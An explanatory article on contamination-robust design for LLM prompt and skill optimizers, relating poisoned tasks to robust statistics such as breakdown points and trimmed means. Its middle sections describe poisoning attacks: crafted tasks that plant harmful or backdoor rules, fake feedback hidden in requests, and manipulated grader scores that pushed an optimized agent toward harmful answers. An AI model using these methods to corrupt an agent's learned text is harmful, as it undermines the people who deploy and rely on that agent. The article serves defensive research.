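# Contamination-Robust Design for Optimizers That Learn from LLM-Generated Critiques

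## How agents are improved by written critiques

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks, often with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. One way to improve an agent is to train it further, which changes the model's numerical weights. Another is to leave the weights alone and improve the text the agent reads before it starts work: its prompt, a file of instructions known as a skill, or a memory of earlier lessons. An optimizer is a program that edits this text, called the learned text. It runs the agent on a set of tasks, has a language model write short critiques that explain what went wrong or right and suggest changes, and revises the learned text based on the critiques.

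*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-5.5's score on a set of spreadsheet tasks from 41.8% to 80.7% without changing the model's weights.

The method depends on trustworthy tasks, though. If an outsider adds a task with a false reference answer, the critique of that task may contain a harmful rule. Once the rule is in the learned text, the agent can follow it on every later task. Contamination-robust design is the attempt to build optimizers that still work when a small fraction of their tasks are bad. Statisticians have studied the same problem in numerical data for decades, under the name robust statistics. Most of their tools need data that one can add, average, measure or sort, and it is not at all obvious that these operations make sense for a paragraph of advice.

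### The loop, step by step

θₜ is the learned text at the start of round t. A task is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is the input and yᵢ is whatever the grader needs. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), yᵢ can be reference answers, scoring rubrics or unit tests for code.

1. Run: the agent A, with θₜ in its context, works on a batch of m tasks and produces outputs oᵢ = A(xᵢ; θₜ).
2. Score: a grader S gives each output a number between 0 and 1, rᵢ = S(oᵢ, yᵢ).
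3. Critique: a language model C reads the learned text, the task, the output and the grading, and writes a critique cᵢ = C(θₜ, xᵢ, oᵢ, yᵢ, rᵢ).
4. Combine: an aggregation step turns the critiques into one text, gₜ = Agg(c₁, …, cₘ).
5. Rewrite: a language model U produces a candidate, θ′ = U(θₜ, gₜ).
6. Accept or reject: the optimizer computes V(θ), the average score on a separate set of validation tasks. If V(θ′) > V(θₜ), the candidate becomes θₜ₊₁. Otherwise θₜ₊₁ = θₜ.

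The loop then starts again with the next batch. The acceptance test in step 6 is a validation gate, which some optimizers omit, keeping every rewrite. The design has otherwise been stable. *STEVE* (2026) still describes run, critique and rewrite steps much like those of the 2024 systems, and *GraphSkillAA* (2026) traces today's skill files back to early prompt optimizers.

S can be a simple program that compares strings, but C and U are language models, and Agg often is too. A model therefore interprets the text passed between steps, and no formula determines how it will interpret a given critique.

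### One step of TextGrad

The best-known version of the loop comes from Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*. They modeled it on the way engineers train neural networks. A network has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is, and the gradient of the loss tells the engineer in which direction to move each weight to reduce it. In TextGrad the critique takes the place of the gradient, which is why researchers also call critiques textual gradients. (Yuksekgonul and colleagues present the term as a metaphor, and Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that it explains the behavior of such systems poorly.)

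In an invented example, a company has an agent that totals expense claims. Its prompt is "Add up the expenses in the message and give the total." The optimizer tries this prompt on three claims.

| Claim | Agent's answer | Reference answer | Critique of the answer | Critique of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi €14, lunch €11, €3 of the lunch refunded | €28 | €22 | The answer adds the refund. A refund lowers the total. | Add an instruction to subtract money that came back. |
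| Hotel $90, dinner €20 | 110 | $90 and €20 | The answer adds dollars to euros. | Tell the agent to keep currencies apart and total each one. |
| Train €30, coffee €4 | €34 | €34 | (none) | (none) |

The optimizer pastes the two critiques of the prompt together and sends them to the rewriting model, which returns a new prompt: "Add up the expenses in the message and give the total. Subtract refunds. If there is more than one currency, give a separate total for each."

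Three operations from calculus have gone into this step in disguise. The last two columns of the table stand in for the chain rule. In a network, the effect of a weight on the loss is the effect of the output on the loss times the effect of the weight on the output:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂o) · (∂o/∂θ)

TextGrad uses model calls where numerical backpropagation multiplies derivatives. The first call produces a critique of the output. The second takes the prompt, the output and that critique, and produces suggestions for improving the prompt. A longer chain of components needs more calls, at most one for each link.

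Training a neural network on a batch adds up the gradients of the individual losses, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. TextGrad uses written critiques in place of numerical gradients, and its sum function concatenates them with line breaks in between.

The third operation is the step. Gradient descent computes θ − α·∂L/∂θ, where the step size α sets how far to move. TextGrad replaces the subtraction with a rewrite, giving a model the current text and the criticisms with an instruction to incorporate them. The only protection against a bad critique within the step is a sentence in the system prompt for this call: "The feedback may be noisy, identify what is important and what is correct."

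Improving agents with written critiques works well on uncontaminated data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-4o critique the answers of a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and kept a new prompt only if it did better on validation tasks. Each run used only 36 training examples, in 12 rounds of three. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting test and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

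### What text lacks

Gradients are vectors, and a vector comes with a good deal of structure that robust statistics takes for granted. Critiques have little of it.

An example that a network already handles perfectly contributes a gradient of zero or close to it, so it barely changes the sum. The closest equivalent for critiques is the empty string, since adding it to other text changes nothing, but LLM critics tend to give feedback even when none is needed. TextGrad's prompt includes the instruction that if the text already works well, "you should not give feedback." Yet in one example from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the agent correctly counts eight animals, and the critique still recommends a shorter answer, on the grounds that this would speed up the program that checks it. Even an empty critique would not guarantee an unchanged prompt, because the rewriting model has been instructed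 to improve something.

A norm measures size, so a statistician can use one to tell that a gradient is suspiciously large or far from all the others. The length of a text has almost nothing to do with its effect. For example, changing "always" to "never" in an instruction barely alters its length but reverses what it does. Software can convert sentences into vectors and measure the distances between them, but those distances may or may not track the harm a critique can do.

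The lack of a scale probably matters most for contamination. Gradients can be averaged because a vector can be multiplied by a number. Each of m gradients gets weight 1/m, so a single bad one among many is diluted. Suppose someone changed the third reference answer in the table from €34 to €30. A critic would look for a reason and might well conclude that drinks do not count. The new prompt would then include the sentence "Leave out drinks." That sentence would not be given a weight of one third. It would apply in full to every later claim, and it would read the same if it had come from one critique in a thousand.

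Melcer and colleagues note that the step size α is undefined in the textual analogy. Yang and colleagues offer a partial substitute, an edit budget that caps the number of changes per round. The budget does not limit the effect of each edit, and a single edit can introduce a harmful rule. The best skill files in their study contained only one to four accepted edits, so one edit could make up a quarter or more of what the optimizer had learned.

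Critiques also have no natural order. The median (the middle value) and the trimmed mean (an average taken after dropping the extremes) both start by sorting numbers, but there is no smallest or largest critique. Vectors have no natural order either, but statisticians can use the distances between them instead, and there is no obvious way to measure distance between texts. The scores rᵢ do not help much, since they rank the agent's outputs and not the critiques. Melcer and colleagues express this difficulty when they write that, under the gradient analogy, the new prompt should have a smaller loss than the old one "for some definition of" smaller.

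Lastly, critiques lack an inverse. Any vector g can be cancelled by −g, so opposite errors in a batch offset each other, and an engineer who later learns that one example was bad can subtract its contribution from the sum. Critiques such as "be brief" and "explain every step" do not cancel, and both can end up in the prompt. Once a model has blended a critique into a paragraph, there may be no separate sentence to remove. *GraphSkillAA* argues that most current optimizers make it hard to revert one part separately because they revise whole texts or complete candidates. A change is easier to revert if the optimizer records it as an addition, deletion or replacement, at least until a later edit builds on it.

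Because of this mismatch, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?*, judged two standard defenses "infeasible" for text: the trimmed mean and Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its neighbors. They saw some promise in detecting outliers through prompts or sentence vectors. They said this in a list of future work, without testing it experimentally. Their judgment is still fair, because each classical tool needs at least one of the missing operations, and a designer has to find a substitute for that operation or a way to do without it.

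### Three ways to combine critiques

A statistician would expect to put a defense against contamination in the aggregation step. Current optimizers mostly aggregate critiques in one of three ways, all chosen for accuracy and convenience with little thought of contamination.

TextGrad concatenates critiques, which keeps every word but makes the combined text long. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem with FedTextGrad, which applies TextGrad to federated learning, where several parties train on their own private data and send only the results to a central server. In FedTextGrad, each party optimizes a prompt and the server merges them. These are finished prompts rather than critiques, but the problem of joining texts is the same. As the number of parties grew, the joined prompt exceeded the 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) that their version of GPT-4 could read at once.

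Larger context windows let an optimizer use more examples at once, but accuracy can still fall before the window is full. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models with a 128,000-token window on algebra problems. About 110 examples fit, because each included a long record of the agent's reasoning, but accuracy began to fall after 50. When the optimizer instead used 350 examples in batches of ten, it beat the best single-large-batch result by more than one percentage point. The paper also found that large batches could produce contradictory advice.

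A merged prompt that Chen and colleagues print, for example, contains the same sentence about precise and descriptive language twice. It also contains a request for a detailed, step-by-step explanation, followed a few paragraphs later by a request for a single number or a brief explanation. The agent has to resolve this conflict on its own.

The alternative is to have a model summarize, which gives a shorter result but was less accurate than concatenation in FedTextGrad. With three parties and the small model Llama-3.1-8B, concatenation reached an accuracy of 0.90 on object counting and 0.94 on GSM8K, against 0.88 and 0.92 for summarizing. The gap was much larger on multistep arithmetic, at 0.69 against 0.55. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to summaries that drop details or pack them too densely for the agent to use. They asked the summarizer to spread information evenly through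 the text, which helped on object counting and GSM8K. When each party had a different kind of task, the gain was only one or two points, within the reported spread of two to three.

*Combee* (2026) describes a similar loss when one model has to condense many critiques at once and writes "far fewer and lower-quality entries." There is no particular reason to expect this loss to remove the poisoned advice. The summarizer in FedTextGrad was instructed to preserve all the original information, and a summarizer that does drop information chooses what to drop by its own judgment of what matters.

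Merging in a tree is a compromise. A model combines a handful of texts into one, does the same for the next handful, and then merges the merged texts until a single one remains. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, use this method on proposed edits to a skill file, with a merge rule that favors recurring advice. If each merge takes in up to B texts, then P proposals need

L = ⌈log_B P⌉

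levels, where the brackets mean rounding up. No single call has to read very much, and calls on the same level can run at the same time. Ni and colleagues compared the tree with editing the skill after every single run, where later edits depend on the order of earlier ones. The tree took about three minutes and the one-by-one method about an hour. For the larger of two agents the tree also gave better results on all three spreadsheet measures. For the smaller agent it was ahead on one and behind on the other two.

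The drawback of a tree is repeated summarizing. A detail from one task reaches the learned text only if it survives L rewrites, and tracing it back to that task is then difficult.

### Fifty-five tasks, two of them poisoned

Suppose, as a fixed case for comparing defenses, that the expenses agent described above learns from n = 55 claims, which the optimizer splits at random into 11 groups of five. The optimizer can process the groups one after another, updating after each, or process them in parallel and merge the 11 resulting texts. Of the 55 claims, k = 2 are poisoned, meaning that someone has crafted them so that the critiques will recommend waiving the receipt check for one supplier. The contamination rate is ε = k/n = 2/55, or about 3.6%.

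Two poisoned critiques in 55 is a low rate overall, but a group of five that contains one of them is 20% poisoned. The two fall into the same group with a probability of 4/54, about 7%, so there will usually be two affected groups and nine clean ones. Merging in a tree, five texts at a time, turns the 55 critiques into 11 texts, then three, then one. In the worst case, the share of texts with a poisoned critique somewhere beneath them rises from 2 in 55 to 2 in 11 to 2 in 3, and the final text always has both beneath it. A merge may have dropped the harmful rule from an affected text, so the count shows only how far the influence of two tasks can spread if nothing stops it.

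Someone can get two claims into such a set without breaking in. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that a vendor may optimize its prompts on customer traffic that its own staff cannot read for privacy reasons. Any customer can then submit a task. *TeleTune* (2026) improves skills from logged telemetry without a live environment, and in such a design, whoever generates the logs supplies the training data.

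Public task sets are another route. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who contributes to a shared benchmark, a collection of questions scraped from the web, or an externally maintained evaluation suite. This attacker can only submit tasks with reference answers and cannot alter the model, the optimizer, the scoring code or the skill file. In the training batch, the reference answer yᵢ determines which outputs count as failures, and therefore what the critic writes about. In the validation tasks, reference answers also help determine which candidate wins, because V is an average of scores against them.

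The grader may also belong to someone else. Zhao and colleagues mention scoring models that run as external services, and human labelers. An outsider who controls one of these can falsify rᵢ without submitting any task. If every score passes through the same service, all 55 claims are exposed, and a defense can't rely on ε being small.

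## What counts as contamination in a set of tasks

If two tasks in a set of 55 are poisoned, the attacker may have added them or replaced honest tasks with them, and may or may not have seen the other tasks. Statisticians specify these details in a contamination model, which states precisely how bad data gets into a sample and what the attacker can do. A defense that works under one model can fail under another.

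### Added tasks and replaced tasks

The best-known model goes back to the statisticians John Tukey and Peter Huber in the early 1960s. Ordinary data comes from a distribution P. Bad data comes from another distribution Q, about which the statistician assumes nothing at all. Each data point has probability ε of coming from Q, so the sample follows the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

In *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data*, Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009) write each observed value as X = (1 − B)Y + BZ, where Y is an ordinary value drawn from a distribution P and Z is a bad one drawn from a distribution Q. B is drawn separately for each data point and equals 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Whoever chooses Q may know P and the statistician's method, but has not seen the ordinary data points.

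For the expenses agent, P produces everyday claims with correct totals, and Q produces whatever the attacker chooses. Because of the coin, the number of poisoned claims varies. At ε = 2/55, a set of 55 claims contains two on average, but it has a 13% chance of containing none and a 5% chance of containing five or more. The rate also has to stay below one half, because above that the bad data could be mistaken for the ordinary data. *LARP* (Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov, 2025) notes that many contamination models allow no meaningful guarantee at such rates.

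The replacement model is stronger, and most of the literature calls it strong contamination. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines it using an adversary who inspects all n ordinary data points, then replaces any εn of them with arbitrary values. The statistician receives the altered sample without knowing which points changed.

Replacement gives the adversary two extra powers, seeing the data and removing some of it. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) separate the two in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*. In their additive model, the adversary sees n honest data points and adds nε/(1 − ε) more, rounded down. With 53 honest claims and ε = 2/55, that makes two extra claims and 55 in total. They point out that security researchers usually mean this model by "data poisoning".

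Submitted tasks fit an additive model, since a customer who sends in a claim cannot delete anyone else's. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the optimizer learns from the existing tasks plus up to a fixed number of new ones, for which the attacker writes both the instruction and the reference answer. The attacker can also read the existing tasks, which is realistic for a public benchmark but less so for private expense claims, where Huber's original version is closer. Replacement fits people with write access, such as the maintainer of an outside evaluation suite or the operator of a system whose logs serve as training data. Experiments can easily blur the distinction between adding and replacing tasks. Koh and colleagues describe an attacker who contributes tasks, but they keep the training set at a fixed size and convert some of its tasks into poisoned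 ones, so adding poison reduces the number of honest tasks.

The difference matters most when a lesson depends on a few tasks. Suppose that only two of the 55 claims lack a receipt, and that their critiques are the only reason the agent learns to ask for one. An attacker who can replace tasks would remove exactly those two and substitute claims that recommend waiving the check. Nothing in the remaining data would contradict the new rule. An attacker who can only add tasks has to leave the two honest claims in place, and the optimizer then sees conflicting advice. (If the optimizer samples a fixed number of tasks from a larger pool, added tasks do push out honest ones, but only at random.)

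For numerical data, the gap between adding and replacing data has a known bound in at least one problem. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies how many data points are needed to decide which of two distributions produced a sample. Contamination that both adds and removes data at rate ε requires at most a constant factor more data than contamination that only adds data at rate 2ε. This is intuitive because each replacement is one removal and one addition. The paper also shows that a tiny increase in ε can sharply increase the amount of data needed, and that a test tuned to a rate slightly below the true one can be no better than guessing. Nobody has proved anything similar for critiques, but it seems wise to round ε up.

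It is harder to say whether keeping the tasks secret helps. Blanc and colleagues proved that in the additive model, an adversary who sees the data has essentially no advantage over one who does not, and *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extended this to removal and replacement. Blanc and colleagues' method is to collect a larger sample than necessary and use a random part of it. For some algorithms, though, the size of the larger sample has to grow with the number of bits needed to describe one data point, and a page of text takes thousands. Canonne and colleagues also found that when testing whether the mean of a normal distribution is zero, an adversary who sees the data forces the statistician to collect more of it. They suggest secrecy as a partial defense. An optimizer with only 55 tasks has no large pool to sample from, so keeping them secret is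 probably worthwhile.

### The rate depends on what one counts

The share of batches with a poisoned task in them can be far higher than ε. Suppose the poisoned tasks fall at random. One task is clean with probability 1 − ε, and all b tasks in a batch are clean with probability (1 − ε)^b. The batch therefore contains at least one poisoned task with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^b.

If 5% of tasks are poisoned, 51% of batches of 14 contain at least one poisoned task. At 1%, most batches do once the batch size b reaches 69. As a rule of thumb, half of the batches are affected when b is about 0.69/ε, where ε is the poisoning rate. Alqallaf and colleagues made this calculation for tables of measurements, in which each cell can be wrong independently and one bad cell contaminates the whole row. They were concerned because standard robust methods assume that most rows are clean.

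The expenses agent has exactly two poisoned claims, so the shares differ slightly from the formula. For groups of five, the formula gives 16.9%, but the exact value is 17.5%.

| Claims per group | Number of groups | Expected share of groups with a poisoned claim | Poisoned share inside such a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 3.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 11 | 17.5% | 20% |
| 11 | 5 | 36.3% | 9% |
| 55 | 1 | 100% | 3.6% |

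(The last column assumes that the two poisoned claims are in different groups, except in the bottom row, where they cannot be.)

When critiques are split into small groups, the contaminated ones appear in only a few groups but make up a large share of each. Larger groups reduce that share to a small minority, but nearly every group then contains some contamination. A defense that discards or outvotes whole groups therefore works better with small groups, while one that looks for odd critiques within a group needs larger groups.

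All this assumes that the optimizer takes tasks in random order. If it takes them in order of arrival, an attacker who controls 5% of the tasks can space them out so that every batch of 20 contains a poisoned task. In random order, only about 64% of batches would contain one. The attacker could also submit many poisoned tasks at once and fill a whole batch. Shuffling the tasks prevents both attacks and takes almost no extra work.

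Contamination can also affect only part of a task. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) distinguishes casewise contamination, in which a whole record is bad, from cellwise contamination, in which individual entries are. A record in the optimizer's data might contain an input, a reference answer and a score. If an attacker takes over the scoring service, every record is contaminated, but only one of its three entries is false. A defense that drops suspicious tasks would leave the optimizer nothing to learn from, whereas a second, independent grader could replace the false scores and keep every task usable.

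Another measure of contamination is the share of contributors who are malicious. If the 55 claims come from 11 customers and one of them sent both poisoned claims, that share is 9%. Capping the number of tasks per customer would limit each customer's influence, but an attacker could get around the cap by opening more accounts.

### Random errors in the reference answers

Most bad tasks are presumably honest mistakes, such as a typo in a reference answer. In such cases, nobody has chosen Q to do harm. Prompt optimizers seem to tolerate these errors surprisingly well.

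Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets: expert-level science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies) and arithmetic with invented operators (Multistep Arithmetic). They deliberately gave the optimizer wrong reference answers for the whole training set, far beyond a small contamination rate. They used the next option on the list for the science questions, a random answer for the puzzles, and the true result plus a random integer between −10 and 10 for the arithmetic. The optimizer worked through 30 training problems in batches of three. They then tested the final prompt on problems with correct reference answers. They ran 30 trials for each setting without a validation gate and five for each setting with one.

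None of the 12 comparisons between correct and wrong training answers showed a significant loss of accuracy, even at a contamination rate of nearly 100%.

How much weight this deserves depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For a large effect, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, Melcer and colleagues calculated a power of 0.79 for each comparison without a gate, which had 30 trials, and 0.12 for each comparison with one, which had five. So the 30-trial results are decent evidence against a large loss, but they could have missed a small one. The five-trial results are hardly evidence, since each of those tests would miss a large loss about seven times out of eight.

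Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly learns the format of the task and general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers within the length limit. It rarely learns anything from one particular question. A wrong answer to a chemistry problem can teach the format just as well as a right one. In a further experiment, they trained for 100 rounds on the same wrong answers, and the agent still did not learn to reproduce them.

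There were exceptions. Without a gate, accuracy on Web of Lies fell significantly when the optimizer had no reference answers. Adding wrong answers to the validation tasks, when the training tasks already had them, lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic (p = 0.024), but this was an exploratory test with five trials per setting.

One of their case studies also shows how much a false critique can affect the optimized prompt. The agent answered "unknown" to every puzzle in one batch. A critic model wrongly stated that one of the puzzles had a definite solution, and the feedback generalized this to all such puzzles. The optimizer then wrote a long, emphatic instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely. This instruction, one of eight sections in the final prompt, clearly raised accuracy, because "unknown" is seldom the right answer in that dataset. The false rule helped only by chance,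 and an attacker would choose one that doesn't help.

Agents that work with websites and other tools may be more sensitive to ordinary faults. In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop whose purchase button is temporarily broken. A critic that blames the prompt may tell the agent to look for other ways to buy things, which is bad advice once the button works again. They added a model that skips tasks when the record suggests an outside fault or inconsistent grading. Success on held-out web tasks rose from 78.7% to 82.1% with one optimizer model and from 79.5% to 84.5% with another. The added model also skips tasks that the agent always solves and supplies examples of earlier successes, so removing faulty tasks may account for only part of the gain.

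An optimizer also learned despite flipped feedback in a much simpler setting. Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, had a model guess which of two colors went with odd and even numbers while the rule reversed several times. With 10% of the feedback flipped at random, TextGrad reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for a prompt that never changed. On this evidence, random errors at realistic rates reduce accuracy only somewhat, and they are a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

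### False feedback

Zhao and colleagues compared attacks through false feedback with attacks through harmful tasks. They used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, for training and 300 for testing. GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the optimizer, and the initial prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." TextGrad ran for 50 steps, with ten requests per step, to increase a score assigned by a separate model. By default, this score measured helpfulness.

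Attack success rate here is the share of test requests that get a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier and fixed rules. It started at 7% or 8%. The change in the table below is the highest rate at any step minus the starting rate. Taking the highest of 50 values exaggerates increases, but Zhao and colleagues did so in every setting, so the comparisons are still useful. They give one figure per setting, without error bars.

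| Setting | Score that the optimizer tried to raise | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | Helpfulness (default) | −0.02 |
| Harmful requests only | Score from a different model | 0.16 |
| Harmful requests only | Correctness | 0.18 |
| Manipulated scores, TextGrad | Harmfulness in place of helpfulness | 0.48 |
| Manipulated scores, Trace | Harmfulness in place of helpfulness | 0.45 |
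| Fake feedback inside the requests | Helpfulness | 0.23 |
| Fake feedback inside the requests | Correctness | 0.48 |
| Fake feedback, 10% of data poisoned | Helpfulness | 0.10 |
| Fake feedback, boundaries highlighted | Helpfulness | 0.07 |

Under the default score, a training set of only harmful requests made the agent slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimizer rewrote the prompt to put safety first. An attacker who controlled the scores did far more damage, even though the optimizer's instructions still specified helpfulness as the goal. The result was similar with Trace, an optimizer that updates quite differently.

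The fake-feedback attacker, who has no access to the grader, puts made-up ratings into the text of the requests. This works because the optimizer receives the submitted text and the real score in the same stream of words, with nothing to separate them. In neural network training, by contrast, a sentence in the training data cannot be mistaken for the loss.

Zhao and colleagues' defense, highlighting, restores some of this separation. It marks where each request begins and ends, so the optimizer can recognize a rating inside a request as part of the submitted text. With highlighting, the change in attack success fell from 0.23 to 0.07. The average helpfulness score during training was 0.61, the same as without fake feedback and slightly higher than the 0.57 under attack without highlighting. Highlighting adds little overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out, but it does not stop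 the attack completely and cannot help when the grader's own scores are false.

With 10% poisoned data, the other 90% of the requests came from a mostly harmless dataset. The share of poisoned requests fell by nine tenths, but the effect fell by only a little more than half, from 0.23 to 0.10. This may be partly because, with ten requests per batch and ε = 0.1, 65% of batches still contain at least one poisoned request, a figure that *Robust estimation of multivariate location and scatter* (2014) gives for ten independent measurements. Zhao and colleagues compare the 0.10 with the −0.02 from the run on harmful requests only, and they list no run on the mostly harmless mixture without fake feedback, so some of the increase could come from the change of data.

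The choice of score mattered about as much as the attack. With no false feedback, switching from helpfulness to correctness moved the result from −0.02 to 0.18. According to Zhao and colleagues, the default helpfulness score also partly measures harmlessness, so optimizing for it teaches the optimizer to refuse more than optimizing for correctness does. Fake feedback combined with the correctness score did as much damage as full control of the scores. A company that chooses a narrow metric for good business reasons can therefore make its optimizer much easier to attack, even if the number of bad tasks stays the same.

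Adding more graders is only a partial remedy for false scores, since judges built on similar models may all make the same mistake.

### Crafted tasks

The two poisoned expense claims are crafted tasks, designed to make the critic recommend a particular rule. The reference answer in such a task can be correct, as long as the critic draws a lesson from it that is harmful on other tasks. The rule may also be a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger appears, the kind Lin and colleagues study.

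Crafted tasks differ from random errors mainly in that they are consistent with one another. If 20 reference answers are off by random amounts, no simple rule explains them all, and an optimizer that looks for general advice has little to learn from them. But two crafted claims that both support waiving the receipt check for the same supplier look like a pattern. The results on wrong answers therefore offer little reassurance about attacks, even though those experiments used a far higher contamination rate than any attacker is likely to reach.

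Even among crafted tasks, the poisoning rate is a poor predictor of whether an attack succeeds. Koh and colleagues varied the size of the training set and the share of poisoned tasks, and checked whether the attacker's exact rule reached the best skill file. At 10%, the attack succeeded with 5 poisoned tasks of 50 and with 40 of 400, but failed with 10 of 100 and 20 of 200. The number of poisoned tasks predicted success no better: ten were enough among 50 tasks and among 200, but not among 100. Every run at 20% or 30% succeeded. Most combinations had only one run, so the irregular results at low rates probably reflect chance in what the critic wrote and which candidates passed the gate, which a defender still has to account for.

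The type of task made a larger difference. In question answering with 30% poisoned tasks, the rule survived in all three runs, and each final skill file produced the attacker's answer on all 200 test questions with the trigger. In spreadsheet editing with 25% poisoned tasks, no run kept the exact rule. The difference of five percentage points in ε clearly doesn't fully explain this, but the type of task may not either, because the two experiments also used different optimizer settings.

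Besides ε, a useful description of contamination should therefore state whether the attacker adds or replaces tasks, what the attacker can see, which parts of a record are false, whether the bad tasks support a common rule, how tasks are assigned to batches, and what score the optimizer tries to raise. For the expenses agent, the attacker adds two claims without having seen the 53 honest ones. The attacker writes the text and the reference answer of both claims but does not control the grader, which scores answers for correctness.

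## How much one poisoned task can change the result

In the expenses example, two poisoned claims make up 3.6% of the tasks. How much harm they can do depends on how strongly the optimizer reacts to a single task. Statisticians measure this sensitivity by influence, which is how far one data point can move the result, and by the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can make the result arbitrarily bad. Both are easy to calculate for averages but need new definitions for text.

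### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Frank Hampel introduced both measures in his doctoral thesis of 1968. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats influence as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, which is any method of computing a number from data. Suppose the data comes from a distribution P, for which the estimator gives T(P). Mix in a small share t of data that all has the value x, and divide the change in the estimate by t:

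IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)P + tδₓ) − T(P)] / t

Here δₓ is the distribution that always gives x. For the mean, IF(x) = x − μ, where μ is the mean of P, so the influence of a bad value grows without limit as the value gets larger. For the median of a standard normal distribution, the influence is about 1.25 for every positive x and −1.25 for every negative x, so a value of a million has the same influence as a value of 3.

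David Donoho and Peter Huber defined the breakdown point for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give their definition in a general form. For a single number it comes to

ε* = (1/n) · min{k : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞},

where x is the original sample of n values and the supremum (the least upper bound) covers every sample x′ that differs from x in at most k values. In words, it is the smallest share of the data that someone has to replace to move the estimate as far as they like.

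Five taxi fares show how the estimators differ. The trimmed mean here drops the lowest and the highest fare and averages the other three.

| Fares (€) | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 1,000 | 207.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 8, 9, 10, 1,000, 1,000 | 405.4 | 339.7 | 10 |
| 8, 9, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 603.4 | 669.7 | 1,000 |

With five fares, it takes one bad value to ruin the mean, two to ruin the trimmed mean and three to ruin the median, so their breakdown points are 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5. (Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, counts the largest number of bad values that an estimator can tolerate, which makes each figure one fifth lower.) With 55 values, it still takes only one bad value to ruin the mean, but six to ruin a trimmed mean that drops five values from each end, and 28 to ruin the median.

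A robust estimate can still move a little. If the €8 fare becomes €1,000, the median rises from €10 to €11, the next fare up. Influence roughly predicts the size of such shifts, but it is a slope, so it is accurate only at low contamination. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls that he introduced the breakdown point to indicate how far the slope remains useful. His rule of thumb is that the slope is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half. For the median of 55 values, a quarter of the breakdown point is about 13%. Two huge values are 3.6% of the data, so they should move the median by about 0.036 × 1.25, or 0.05 standard deviations.

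### Where the limit of one half comes from

The median breaks down only when about half of the data is bad, and researchers in robust statistics often treat one half as a natural limit. Davies and Gather argue that the limit depends on equivariance, which means that the estimate moves with the data. If every fare rises by €5, for example, the estimate of a typical fare should also rise by €5.

The proof is short. Take a sample of six values that includes 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3. Keep these three, and replace the others with copies of them shifted up by a large amount λ:

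A = (1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ)

Subtracting λ from every value in A gives a second sample that also contains 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, but with the other three values far below them. Both samples differ from the original in only three values. If three bad values could move the estimate only a limited distance, the estimates for both samples would stay within that distance of the original estimate, whatever λ is. But equivariance makes the two estimates differ by exactly λ, which can be arbitrarily large. So for any equivariant estimator, three bad values out of six can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

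Without equivariance the limit no longer holds, because an estimator that gives the same answer for all data never breaks down. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, point out that such an estimator need not be absurd. The law tells German insurers which life expectancies to use, so it could require them to assume 75 years for every man. The textual counterpart of this estimator is an optimizer that ignores all critiques, which nobody can poison but which learns nothing. A high breakdown point is therefore useful only if the optimizer still improves the agent on honest tasks.

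The closest equivalent in text to adding €5 to every value is probably renaming. If one supplier's name is replaced with another's in every critique, the learned text should change in the same way. But the proof needs a transformation that moves the estimate arbitrarily far when repeated, and repeated renaming only moves from one supplier to another and eventually back. Davies and Gather mention a similar case in statistics, where the natural transformation for yes-or-no data is to swap yes and no, and some estimators that respect this swap have a breakdown point of 1. A language model may not even respect renaming, since it may react differently to a supplier it knows from its training data.

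So no theorem puts the limit for text at one half, and no optimizer is guaranteed to get near it. The numerical definition also fails in a more basic way, because the agent's accuracy always lies between 0 and 1 and can never move an infinite distance. Under that definition, an optimizer that reduced accuracy to zero would not have broken down.

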